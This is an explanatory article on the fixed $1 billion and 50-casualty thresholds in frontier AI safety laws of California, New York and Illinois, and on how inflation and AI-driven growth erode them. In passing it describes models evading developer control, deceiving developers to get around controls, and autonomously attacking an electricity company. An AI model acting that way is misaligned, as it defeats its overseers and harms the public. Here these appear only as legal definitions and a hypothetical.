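# Fixed Dollar Thresholds in AI Law Under Inflation and AI-Driven Growth

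## What do AI laws count in lives, and what do they count in dollars?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems whose training takes the most computing power. All three laws set the same harm threshold, the level of harm at which they treat an AI risk as catastrophic: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The count of people will mean the same thing in twenty years, but $1 billion will buy less by then if prices keep rising, and will be a smaller share of the economy if the economy keeps growing. The relation between the two figures therefore changes over time without any legislature voting to change it.

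California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, and WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes it as modeled on the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard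 because the large developers operate in all three states. If so, one pair of figures, one in lives and one in dollars, will apply to most of the US market.

### The definition

The two figures are only part of the definition. In the California text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's work on or release of the model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes some risks of any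 size, including those from lawful activity of the federal government and from the output of information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

The final New York and Illinois laws use the same figures and the same list. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the codified text, has "more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, has the same thresholds in numerals.

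The dollar threshold applies to a "single incident," but none of the three laws explains where one incident ends and the next begins. It is therefore unclear whether ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would reach the threshold, even though together they would cost their victims $2 billion.

It is also unclear which losses count toward the $1 billion. The laws count damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible. Wrecked machinery clearly qualifies, and stolen funds presumably do too, since the laws list theft. Wages lost in a blackout and hospital bills for the injured are more doubtful. The laws do specify that a fall in the value of equity, meaning shares in a company, does not count as property damage. California and Illinois each say this in a sentence, and New York says it in a separate section, found in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend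 the general business law* (2026). A company worth $1 trillion on the stock market loses $1 billion in value when its share price falls by 0.1%, so without the exclusion almost any incident at a very large listed company could have qualified as a catastrophe.

These laws also use dollar amounts to set fines and to define a "large frontier developer", on whom most of the duties fall. Such a developer must have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The $1 billion threshold is the only dollar figure that measures harm. A frontier model must have taken more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a test that involves neither people nor money.

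### What the threshold controls

The definition mostly controls paperwork, though the paperwork is fairly serious. Crossing the line does not oblige a developer to withdraw a model or compensate victims under any of the three laws. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from its own internal use of its models. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send a state agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have a yearly outside audit of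 their compliance.

The definition covers a foreseeable risk that an incident will do damage on this scale, so in most cases a developer will apply the two figures to a forecast. The developer might ask, for example, whether a model could plausibly help someone destroy more than $1 billion of property in one attack. Nobody can forecast such losses to within a few percent, so a year's inflation will hardly affect any single assessment. Any reason to worry about inflation has to come from its cumulative effect over many years.

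The laws address harm that has already happened by requiring developers to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) if even one person is hurt as a result, and any loss of control that injures or kills someone. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the remaining category, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, depends directly on the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The dollar threshold therefore matters for reporting mainly when an incident, such as a large cyberattack, destroys a great deal of property and injures nobody.

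Whistleblower protection is the other consequence in California and Illinois, which forbid a developer to punish certain safety staff for disclosing a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and so has to judge whether the possible harm is large enough. The protection also covers disclosures that the developer has broken the AI law itself, regardless of the size of the harm. New York's act has no such protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists it, along with outside audits, among the provisions missing from the final version.

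In two earlier texts, a dollar figure could have helped decide whether a product reached the market. Under the RAISE Act as Hochul first signed it, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the term the Act then used. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows a similar bar on release in California's earlier bill, which never became law. In the three current laws, the figure helps decide what a developer must examine and disclose, so an error in it has smaller consequences.

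### The implied ratio

The implied ratio is the dollar threshold divided by the casualty threshold: $1 billion / 50 people = $20 million per person. The table gives this ratio for the three laws and the earlier texts they developed from.

| Law or bill | Casualty line (killed or seriously injured) | Dollar line | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed 2024 | "mass casualties", with no number | at least $500 million | none |
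| SB 53, California, summer 2025 draft | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, California, as enacted 2025 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first signed 2025 | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million |

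"More than 50 people" means at least 51, and $1 billion / 51 is about $19.6 million per casualty. The round figure of $20 million is close enough for what follows.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's high-profile AI safety bill, in September 2024, as eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* recounts. The bill is an exception because it paired $500 million with "mass casualties" and did not define the term. The ratio would have been $20 million per person if a court had read the term as 25 people, or $5 million if it had read it as 100. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill specified only mass casualties and no dollar threshold.

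In both California and New York, the ratio doubled from $10 million to $20 million per casualty because the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 while the dollar threshold stayed at $1 billion. A higher ratio gives people more weight relative to property, since fewer casualties match the same sum. In New York, however, the two versions' dollar thresholds do not measure exactly the same losses. The first version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted "damages to rights in money or property", a broader phrase than damage to or loss of property. It also had no equity exclusion and no single-incident condition.

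There are two separate reasons not to read the $20 million as the value that three legislatures have put on a life.

The ratio is per casualty. The laws add deaths and serious injuries together, and none of them defines a serious injury. A figure per death therefore requires assumptions about the mix of deaths and injuries and about how bad an injury is relative to a death. If 10 of the 50 casualties die and 40 are seriously injured, and a serious injury is a quarter as bad as a death, the 50 casualties are equivalent to 20 deaths, and $1 billion / 20 is $50 million per death. With the same mix but no weight on injuries, the figure is $100 million. It falls to $20 million only if all 50 die or an injury is as bad as a death, so $20 million is the lowest possible figure per death as long as an injury is no worse than a death.

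The second reason is that the ratio is an inference, which no legislature has stated as a value of life. California's and New York's acts open with legislative findings that give reasons for overseeing frontier AI but not for choosing either number. The Illinois act has no findings. Perhaps the drafters thought that 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage were about equally bad. They may equally well have picked two round numbers, each marking a disaster that a state could not ignore, without comparing them. The structure of the definition somewhat favors this second account, because a legislature setting an exchange rate would have let the two kinds of harm add up. Under the definition, an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property misses both thresholds and is not catastrophic, even though at $20 million per person the deaths alone would count as $800 million and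 the whole incident as $1.7 billion.

SB 1047 comes closest to treating lives and dollars as equivalent. Besides casualties and $500 million in damage, the bill's definition of "critical harm" covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", a phrase that is hard to apply without putting deaths and dollars on one scale. The enacted laws have no similar provision.

The ratio is still useful because meeting either threshold has the same legal result, whatever the drafters had in mind. It measures how the definition balances harm to people against harm to property, and that balance can change even if nobody chose it.

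### People, dollars and drift

The nominal value of a sum is the figure as written, and its real value is what it buys after correcting for price changes. The $1 billion in these laws is nominal because the definition does not specify which year's prices apply. If prices rise by 25 percent, the threshold will still be $1 billion, but that sum will buy only what $800 million bought before.

Drift is a change in the practical effect of a fixed dollar figure that is caused by rising prices or a growing economy rather than by a decision. The usual remedy is indexing, which adjusts the figure automatically using a published statistic. Most US indexing clauses use the Consumer Price Index (CPI), the official measure of the prices households pay. Indexing to the CPI keeps the figure's real value roughly constant without a legislature having to revise it every few years.

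A fixed dollar threshold also shrinks relative to the economy when real output grows, even if prices stay the same. Nominal GDP, the value of a country's yearly output at current prices, rises with both inflation and real growth, which is the production of more or better goods and services. In an economy that produces $20 trillion a year, $1 billion is one part in 20,000 of output. If output doubles to $40 trillion with no change in prices, $1 billion is one part in 40,000. A richer economy also tends to have more property, and more valuable property, within reach of any one accident or attack. Indexing the threshold to the CPI would not correct for these effects of real growth.

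Government agencies already compare money with deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the dollar amount they assign to each expected death prevented when they weigh a safety rule's costs against its benefits. They base it on what people pay to reduce small risks of death, and it is not a price for any particular person's life. Agencies update the VSL for changes in prices and incomes, which makes it a natural comparison for a fixed ratio of dollars to casualties, although the VSL is per death and the ratio is per casualty.

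The laws set a threshold of either a number of casualties or a nominal sum of money, and inflation lowers the real value of only the sum. A cyberattack that injures nobody and destroys property worth $600 million at 2026 prices falls short of the dollar threshold. Once prices have risen by 70 percent, the same attack on the same property does $1.02 billion of damage and crosses it, while an attack that seriously injures 40 people still falls short of the casualty threshold by the same margin. The implied ratio stays at $20 million per casualty, but if prices doubled, that would buy only what $10 million bought in 2026. New York signed a law with a ratio of $10 million per casualty in December 2025 and replaced that ratio three months later.

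## What do these laws say about updating their figures?

None of the three states' laws indexes its $1 billion harm threshold to prices or clearly lets an agency revise it. The only clear way to change the threshold is to pass another statute, as New York did to replace its ratio. All three laws require a yearly report that may recommend changes, but California's report need not consider the harm threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have raised its dollar figures each year without a vote.

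### SB 1047's inflation clause

In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the $500 million threshold in the definition of critical harm was to be adjusted every year from January 1, 2026, by the change in the California CPI over the previous calendar year. The state's Department of Industrial Relations publishes that index. If it had risen by 3 percent in each of the first two years, the threshold would have gone to $515 million and then to $530.45 million. The clause rounds the result to the nearest $100, which changes a sum this large by at most one part in ten million, so the drafters probably borrowed the wording from laws about much smaller amounts.

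A nearly identical clause covered the cost of training. SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The cost threshold was $10 million for a model made by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The clause seems to have been meant to index both figures, though it refers to "the dollar amount" in the singular. But the $10 million figure appears again in the next subdivision, which covers copies and modified versions of covered models and has no inflation clause. After the first adjustment, the two figures would have differed. SB 53 also states its $1 billion figure twice, so anyone who adds indexing to it could make the same small mistake.

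The CPI was also a poor guide for the training-cost figures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), concluded that the Legislature might have to lower the $100 million cost threshold if models trained with 10^26 operations came to cost less than that and turned out to be dangerous, because the bill would no longer cover them. Indexing would have made this problem worse by raising the threshold with consumer prices while the cost of computing fell. The objection is much weaker for the harm figure, because repairing a power station or replacing a warehouse of stock generally costs more when prices rise, even though the CPI measures household purchases rather than the kinds of property a cyberattack might destroy.

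Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency was to reset the computing thresholds by regulation each year, starting by January 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not change the dollar amounts. This was reasonable, since a published statistic can measure inflation, but deciding how much computing power makes a model dangerous takes judgment.

### California's yearly review

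SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, has no inflation clause. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the $1 billion threshold appears in the Business and Professions Code, where it governs developers' duties, and again in the Labor Code, where it governs whistleblower protection. If the Legislature raised only the first figure, the law could protect an employee who warned about a property risk that the developer no longer had to assess as catastrophic.

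Section 22757.14 of the act instead requires a yearly review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend any changes it thinks necessary to three definitions: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". It is meant to keep the three definitions in line with technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted national and international standards. The department must also consider similar thresholds in other laws, the views of interested groups, and how easily a company can tell in advance whether the act covers it, but the section does not mention prices.

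The review covers one dollar figure, the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". The department has to assess whether that definition still identifies well-resourced developers, which a fixed figure will do less well as company revenues grow. California will therefore have a regular occasion to notice drift in the revenue threshold, but nobody is required to raise the $1 billion harm threshold. The department could presumably comment on it anyway, and the Legislature can change it at any time without a recommendation.

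The department's recommendations take effect only if the Legislature enacts them. Earlier drafts went further, giving the Attorney General direct power to update definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes this as a power to adjust which developers the bill covered, and lists its removal among changes made to meet opponents' concerns. On that description, the earlier drafts would still have left the harm threshold to the Legislature.

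The same list of changes shows that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At 3 percent annual inflation, prices take about 54 years to rise fivefold. A single round of negotiation can therefore change a figure more than decades of inflation would, which is some reason not to treat the starting figure as precisely chosen.

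The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not explain why SB 53 dropped the indexing clause. Its analysis contrasts SB 1047's board with SB 53's advisory review as ways to update each bill's scope, but it does not mention inflation or the earlier clause. The drafters may have thought the higher dollar figure left enough room. At 3 percent inflation, SB 1047's $500 million would have taken more than 23 years of adjustments to reach SB 53's starting figure of $1 billion. Or Wiener's office may simply have left the clause out when it wrote a narrower bill. Both explanations are guesses, and neither shows that anyone considered indexing and rejected it.

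The drafters had advice about keeping figures current. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose June 2025 report the analysis quotes at length. The group urged policymakers to make sure they could update specific quantitative values and even replace the measures themselves. But it was writing about which models and developers a law should cover, and about the pace of change in AI. Newsom's veto message also called for adaptability to new technology. SB 53's review follows this thinking closely, which may be why it does not cover a figure that goes out of date for a reason unrelated to AI.

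The first review had not appeared by August 7, 2026. On that date, the state's register of agency reports listed a deadline of January 1, 2027 and no filing in its entry for the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department's page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the criteria in the statute.

### Wider reports in New York and Illinois

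New York and Illinois require fewer reports in the early years, but those reports can cover more. Under the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year from January 1, 2028. The report must include "recommended updates to this article, if any", which means the whole RAISE Act, including its $1 billion threshold. The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both chambers and the senior members of two technology committees. SB 315, from the Illinois General Assembly, has almost the same phrase. It requires the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Attorney General, to report by January 1, 2029, and every year after that.

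Either body's mandate therefore allows it to recommend a higher dollar threshold or an indexing clause. The words "if any" also allow it to make no recommendations, even for twenty years. Neither act requires the reporting body to check the act's dollar figures against inflation.

| Law or bill | How the $500 million or $1 billion can change | What the regular review covers | First review due |
|---|---|---|---|
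| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | automatically each year, by the California CPI | computing thresholds, by binding regulation | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 53, California | new statute | three definitions, not including catastrophic risk | January 1, 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | new statute | the whole act | from January 1, 2028 |
| SB 315, Illinois | new statute | the whole act | January 1, 2029 |

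Section 1429 of New York's act also lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". This might seem to let the office adjust the threshold for inflation without the legislature.

An agency probably could not change the figure directly by rule. The legislature wrote "one billion dollars" into the definition, so a rule that substituted $1.2 billion would contradict the statute. New York's courts also limit agencies to carrying out laws rather than making policy. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's indoor smoking rules because the agency had made choices that belonged to the legislature.

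A less direct rule would be harder to judge. The act does not explain how to value damaged property, and the office could plausibly issue a rule on that, for example by choosing between replacement cost and market value. If the office also told developers to convert every loss into 2027 prices before comparing it with $1 billion, the rule would have the same effect as indexing the threshold without changing the number in the statute. The office could call this a method of measurement, but a developer or the Attorney General could answer that the $1 billion refers to dollars at the time of the damage. That reading is more natural, since the legislature could easily have named a base year and did not.

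Section 1429 also lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. This power is broader, but it cannot be used to correct for inflation, because raising the threshold to keep pace with prices would release some developers from duties rather than add requirements. It might, however, let the office ask for reports on incidents well below $1 billion, which would make the exact dollar threshold matter less for reporting in New York.

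### New York's change by statute

A legislature can change a harm threshold quickly when there is an agreement to do it, as New York's did with the RAISE Act. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it early in the next session, and Hochul signed the first version of the act on that understanding in December 2025. On January 8, 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to repeal and replace the whole article. Hochul signed the new article in March, which cut the casualty threshold from 100 to more than 50 and left the $1 billion figure unchanged.

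The purpose of the change was to match California. When Hochul signed the act, she presented it as building on California's framework and giving the leading technology states a common benchmark. The New York State Senate's amending bill does not name California or explain the new number, but its definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53 almost word for word. Its opening finding, that New York leads the world in AI research, is also California's with the state's name changed. Inflation cannot explain the change, because prices would have had to double in those three months to justify halving the number of people, and a legislature worried about inflation would more naturally have raised the dollar figure.

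This episode is only weak evidence that legislatures will keep the ratio up to date. New York had a finished text to copy and a governor who wanted the amendments. An inflation adjustment would have neither unless another state moved first. Now that New York matches California and Illinois, the common standard makes each state's figure easier to defend but harder to change alone, because a state would gain little by doing so. If New York raised its threshold to $1.3 billion to make up for rising prices, a developer operating in all three states would still have to apply $1 billion in the other two. Indexing in one state would also break the match at the first adjustment.

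### Fines that follow turnover

One maximum fine in the European Union's AI Act can rise with a company's turnover. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million, and if its turnover doubles, through inflation or growth, the maximum doubles too. The fixed sum still loses value over time, but it sets the maximum only for smaller companies.

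The American laws, by contrast, cap fines at fixed dollar amounts. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that just qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue, and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. California once considered a proportional fine. SB 1047 would have let a court impose a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. That maximum would have grown with the size of training runs, though it would have fallen with the price of computing.

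A share of turnover suits a fine, which is meant to hurt the company that pays it, but would make little sense as a measure of harm, because the loss of a hospital is just as great when the developer responsible is rich. The EU act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property without setting a euro figure. Inflation cannot erode that test, but a company has to decide how much damage is serious, or wait for a regulator or court to decide.

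## How fast does inflation lower the thresholds, and what does that change?

At 2.5 percent annual inflation, the $1 billion threshold will be worth about $781 million in today's dollars after ten years and about $477 million after thirty. The laws will therefore come to cover less destructive incidents and smaller developers, and their maximum fines will be worth less. These changes are too small to matter much over five years but are large over thirty, if the figures stay in place that long.

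### The formula

The real value of a fixed sum after t years, in the prices of the starting year, is:

real value = threshold / (1 + inflation rate)^t

At 3 percent inflation, prices rise by a factor of (1.03)^10, or about 1.344, over ten years, so a fixed $1 billion threshold is then worth about $744 million in starting-year dollars. The threshold loses half its real value when (1 + inflation rate)^t reaches 2, after t = ln 2 / ln(1 + inflation rate) years.

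| Yearly inflation | Years to lose half | $1 billion after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | $906 million | $820 million | $552 million |
| 2.5% | 28 | $884 million | $781 million | $477 million |
| 3% | 23 | $863 million | $744 million | $412 million |
| 5% | 14 | $784 million | $614 million | $231 million |

The implied ratio loses real value at the same pace as the dollar threshold, because the casualty threshold stays at 50 people. At 2.5 percent inflation, $20 million per casualty is worth about $15.6 million in real terms after ten years. Each casualty then corresponds to less property damage, so property damage counts for more relative to casualties. At that rate, inflation would take 28 years to undo the doubling of the ratio in California and New York.

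### The loss since September 2025

SB 53 became law in September 2025. From that month to October 2026, the national CPI rose 3.9 percent, from 324.800 to 337.511, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025, 2026). In September 2025 dollars, the $1 billion threshold is now worth about $962 million and the implied ratio about $19.2 million. California would have to raise the threshold to about $1.039 billion to restore its original value.

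These index figures are not seasonally adjusted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against using adjusted figures to update payments or contracts, because it revises them for five years afterwards.

Prices rose 3.7 percent from September 2025 to September 2026. If that rate continued, $1 billion would lose half its value in about 19 years. But energy prices rose about 20 percent over those twelve months, which accounts for roughly a third of the total increase, and a jump like that may not recur. Excluding food and energy, prices rose 2.6 percent.

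Illinois adopted the same $1 billion threshold in July 2026, after some of this inflation had happened, so its threshold started slightly below California's in real terms.

SB 1047's indexing clause would have raised its $500 million threshold for the first time in January 2026. The state index that the clause used averaged 341.951 in 2024 and 352.508 in 2025, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Consumer Price Index (1955-2026)* (2026). That 3.09 percent rise would put the threshold at $515,436,400 now, rounded to the nearest $100 as the clause required. The clause might also have been read as comparing December 2024 with December 2025, which gives about $516.0 million. In the first half of 2026, the state index was about 3 to 3.5 percent higher than a year earlier. If the whole year turns out the same, the next adjustment, in January 2027, would raise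 the threshold to roughly $532 million.

The clause would have worked despite the missing price data for October 2025, when a federal government shutdown prevented collection. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Important Notice Regarding the Publication of the California Consumer Price Index* (2025) announced that there would be no state figure for that month and no specific instructions for measuring inflation without it. The department still published an annual average, which was all the clause needed. A clause that compared one October with the next would have lacked an official figure for the comparison in both 2025 and 2026.

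### A cyberattack that crosses the threshold

Suppose that in late 2026 a frontier model, acting without human oversight, attacks a regional electricity company. It ruins transformers and control equipment that cost $600 million to replace, and destroys data that cost $340 million to restore. Nobody is hurt. The total is $940 million, which is $60 million short of the threshold. (The example assumes that the cost of restoring data counts as damage to property.)

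If both costs rise by 3 percent a year, the same attack on the same equipment would do $997 million of damage after two years and $1.027 billion after three. In late 2029 it would qualify as a catastrophe, even though it would destroy no more than it would have in 2026. The developer would have to report it to the state as harm from a catastrophic risk. Even before any such attack, a large developer would have to treat the possibility as a catastrophic risk if it thought its next model could plausibly carry one out.

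The date when the attack crosses the threshold depends on repair costs, which can move differently from the CPI. Suppose equipment prices rise by 3 percent a year but the cost of restoring data falls by 5 percent a year, perhaps because better backup software saves labor. The total then takes ten years to pass $1 billion. If repair costs stopped rising, the attack would never cross the threshold, even if the CPI kept rising.

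According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the price of goods other than food and energy rose only 0.7 percent between September 2025 and September 2026, while the price of everything households buy rose 3.7 percent. These goods include cars, clothes and furniture, so they are closer to replaceable property than rent or gasoline is, though they are still very different from transformers. If the cost of repairing property has risen at the same rate as the price of these goods, the threshold has lost less than 1 percent of its practical value in a year. The CPI calculation may therefore overstate the threshold's loss of value so far, though over a longer period it could just as easily understate it.

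### Only the property route widens

An incident qualifies if it meets either the casualty threshold or the property damage threshold, so inflation widens the definition only by letting in incidents that do less property damage in real terms. Inflation cannot remove an incident from the definition, since one that kills 60 people qualifies even if it does no property damage.

Inflation therefore extends coverage to a narrow band of incidents. After ten years of 2.5 percent inflation, these are incidents that cause between $781 million and $1 billion of damage in starting-year prices and kill or seriously injure no more than 50 people. Incidents in that damage range with more deaths or serious injuries were already covered.

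Nobody knows how many incidents the band will contain, because there is no record of AI catastrophes. For many kinds of disaster, smaller losses are more common than larger ones. If AI incidents above $500 million were twice as common as those above $1 billion, halving the real threshold would double the number that qualify through property damage. They would still be very rare, so reports of actual incidents might hardly increase. The effect on risk assessments could be larger, because a developer has to consider every foreseeable attack of this size, including the many that will never happen.

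### Revenue thresholds and penalty caps

Inflation also lowers the real value of the other fixed dollar figures in the three laws, but the effects do not all go in the same direction. The table shows those real values at 2.5 percent inflation.

| Figure | After 5 years | After 30 years | Effect of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion harm threshold | $884 million | $477 million | more incidents count |
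| $500 million revenue threshold | $442 million | $238 million | more developers count as large |
| $1 million penalty cap | $884,000 | $477,000 | sanctions weaken |
| $3 million penalty cap | $2.65 million | $1.43 million | sanctions weaken |

A developer whose revenue only keeps up with prices will eventually count as large without having grown. One with $400 million in revenue would pass the $500 million threshold in the eighth year of 3 percent inflation. It would then take on a large developer's duties. It could also face fines for the first time, because the civil penalties in SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, apply only to large frontier developers. So do the main penalties in New York's amending bill, published by the New York State Senate.

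Even so, inflation probably matters least for the revenue threshold. The threshold applies only to companies that train frontier models, and few small firms can afford that. Those that can are also likely to have revenue growing much faster than prices. Thirteen months of inflation have lowered the real value of the $500 million threshold to about $481 million, and a company whose revenue doubles every year grows from $481 million to $500 million in about three weeks. Since the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, inflation on this scale would at most make such a company count as large one year earlier.

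Inflation lowers the real value of the penalty caps, which works against the purpose of the laws. In California, the $1 million cap covers every violation. In New York and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), in Illinois, it covers only the first, and a $3 million cap applies after that. For a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue that grows only with prices, a $1 million fine is 0.02 percent of revenue now and would be just under 0.01 percent after thirty years of 2.5 percent inflation. Both shares are tiny, so the cap's low starting level limits its deterrent effect more than inflation does. Because the caps apply to each violation, an Attorney General who can prove several violations can seek several fines.

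New York's act also contains a charge that will keep up with inflation without an indexing clause. Large developers must pay a share of the operating expenses of the state office that administers the act, and those expenses will rise as salaries and rents do. But the penalty for failing to file the required disclosure statement is fixed at $1,000 a day. After thirty years of 2.5 percent inflation, it would be worth $477 a day in starting-year prices.

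Together, these effects make the laws apply to more incidents and more companies but weaken the penalties for violations. Someone who wants stricter regulation therefore has a reason to index the penalty caps and leave the two thresholds alone, while a developer has a reason to index the thresholds and leave the caps alone. Indexing every figure would keep the original balance, which may or may not have been a good one.

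### Five years and thirty

Over five years, inflation is a weak reason to change the harm threshold. At 2.5 percent annual inflation, the threshold loses 12 percent of its real value. A damage estimate could easily change by more than that depending on whether the assessor values old equipment at replacement cost or market price, and the laws do not specify which to use. Forecasts of damage from an attack that has not happened are even less precise.

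Prices rose faster than that between 2020 and 2025, when California's index increased 23.5 percent, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. That would have cut a $1 billion threshold to about $809 million in 2020 prices. That drop is noticeable but still within the uncertainty of most such forecasts.

The effect is much larger over thirty years. The same index rose from 154.0 in 1995 to 352.5 in 2025, an average of about 2.8 percent a year. A $1 billion threshold set in 1995 would therefore have been worth $437 million in 1995 prices by 2025. The choice of accounting method is unlikely to hide a drop that large. High inflation can cause the same drop much sooner. California's index rose from 40.6 in 1972 to 97.3 in 1982, a slightly larger percentage increase in ten years than in the thirty after 1995.

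These laws may not last until 2055 in anything like their present form. The computing threshold will probably look out of date well before then, and a legislature that reopens the definitions could correct the dollar figures at the same time. But it could also leave them unchanged, as New York did with its $1 billion figure when it repealed and replaced its entire AI article in 2026. A round number can stay in the law through several rewrites if each drafter copies it from the previous text, or from another state's law, without checking what it is now worth.

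## What would faster growth from AI do to a fixed dollar line?

A fixed threshold loses purchasing power and also shrinks relative to the economy. With 2.5 percent inflation and 2 percent real growth a year, $1 billion falls to about 64 percent of its starting share of US output after ten years. If AI raised real growth to 10 percent a year, the share would fall to about 30 percent of its starting level. If growth reached 30 percent a year, it would fall to about 6 percent. Economists disagree about whether such rates are realistic, and US growth is still within its ordinary range. Whether a smaller share would mean that the laws cover lesser harms depends on what happens to prices, how much property one incident can reach, and whether a loss matters less in a richer country.

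### The calculation

The threshold's share of nominal GDP after t years is:

share = starting share / [(1 + inflation rate) × (1 + real growth rate)]^t

With 2.5 percent inflation and 2 percent real growth, the bracket is 1.025 × 1.02 = 1.0455, so nominal GDP grows by about 4.55 percent a year. In the table, inflation stays at 2.5 percent and only real growth changes.

| Yearly real growth | Share left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Years to lose half | Threshold that would keep the share constant for 10 years |
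|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 64% | 26% | 15.6 | $1.56 billion |
| 10% | 55% | 30% | 3% | 5.8 | $3.32 billion |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 0.02% | 2.4 | $17.6 billion |

Indexing the threshold to the CPI would raise it to $1.28 billion after ten years in every row. That increase would close about half of the gap at ordinary growth, but almost none of it at 30 percent growth.

When California enacted SB 53 in the third quarter of 2025, US GDP was running at a yearly rate of $31.18 trillion, and the country produced $1 billion worth of goods and services in about 17 minutes. By the third quarter of 2026, the rate was $33.01 trillion, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, and the same output took about 16 minutes. SB 53's $1 billion threshold therefore fell by 5.5 percent as a share of GDP in a year, and California would need to raise it to about $1.059 billion to restore that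 share.

These figures will change slightly. In its January 2026 update, *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*, from the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, listed $31.095 trillion for the third quarter of 2025, about 0.3 percent less than the figure now in use.

### Why growth might become explosive

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. His argument starts from the long-run history of growth, which took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. One explanation is that growth speeds itself up, because new ideas raise output, higher output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas.

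The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Since about 1900, output per head in the most advanced economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. Davidson claims that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do people's work, including research, then higher output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output. A country could add computers faster than it can add adult workers.

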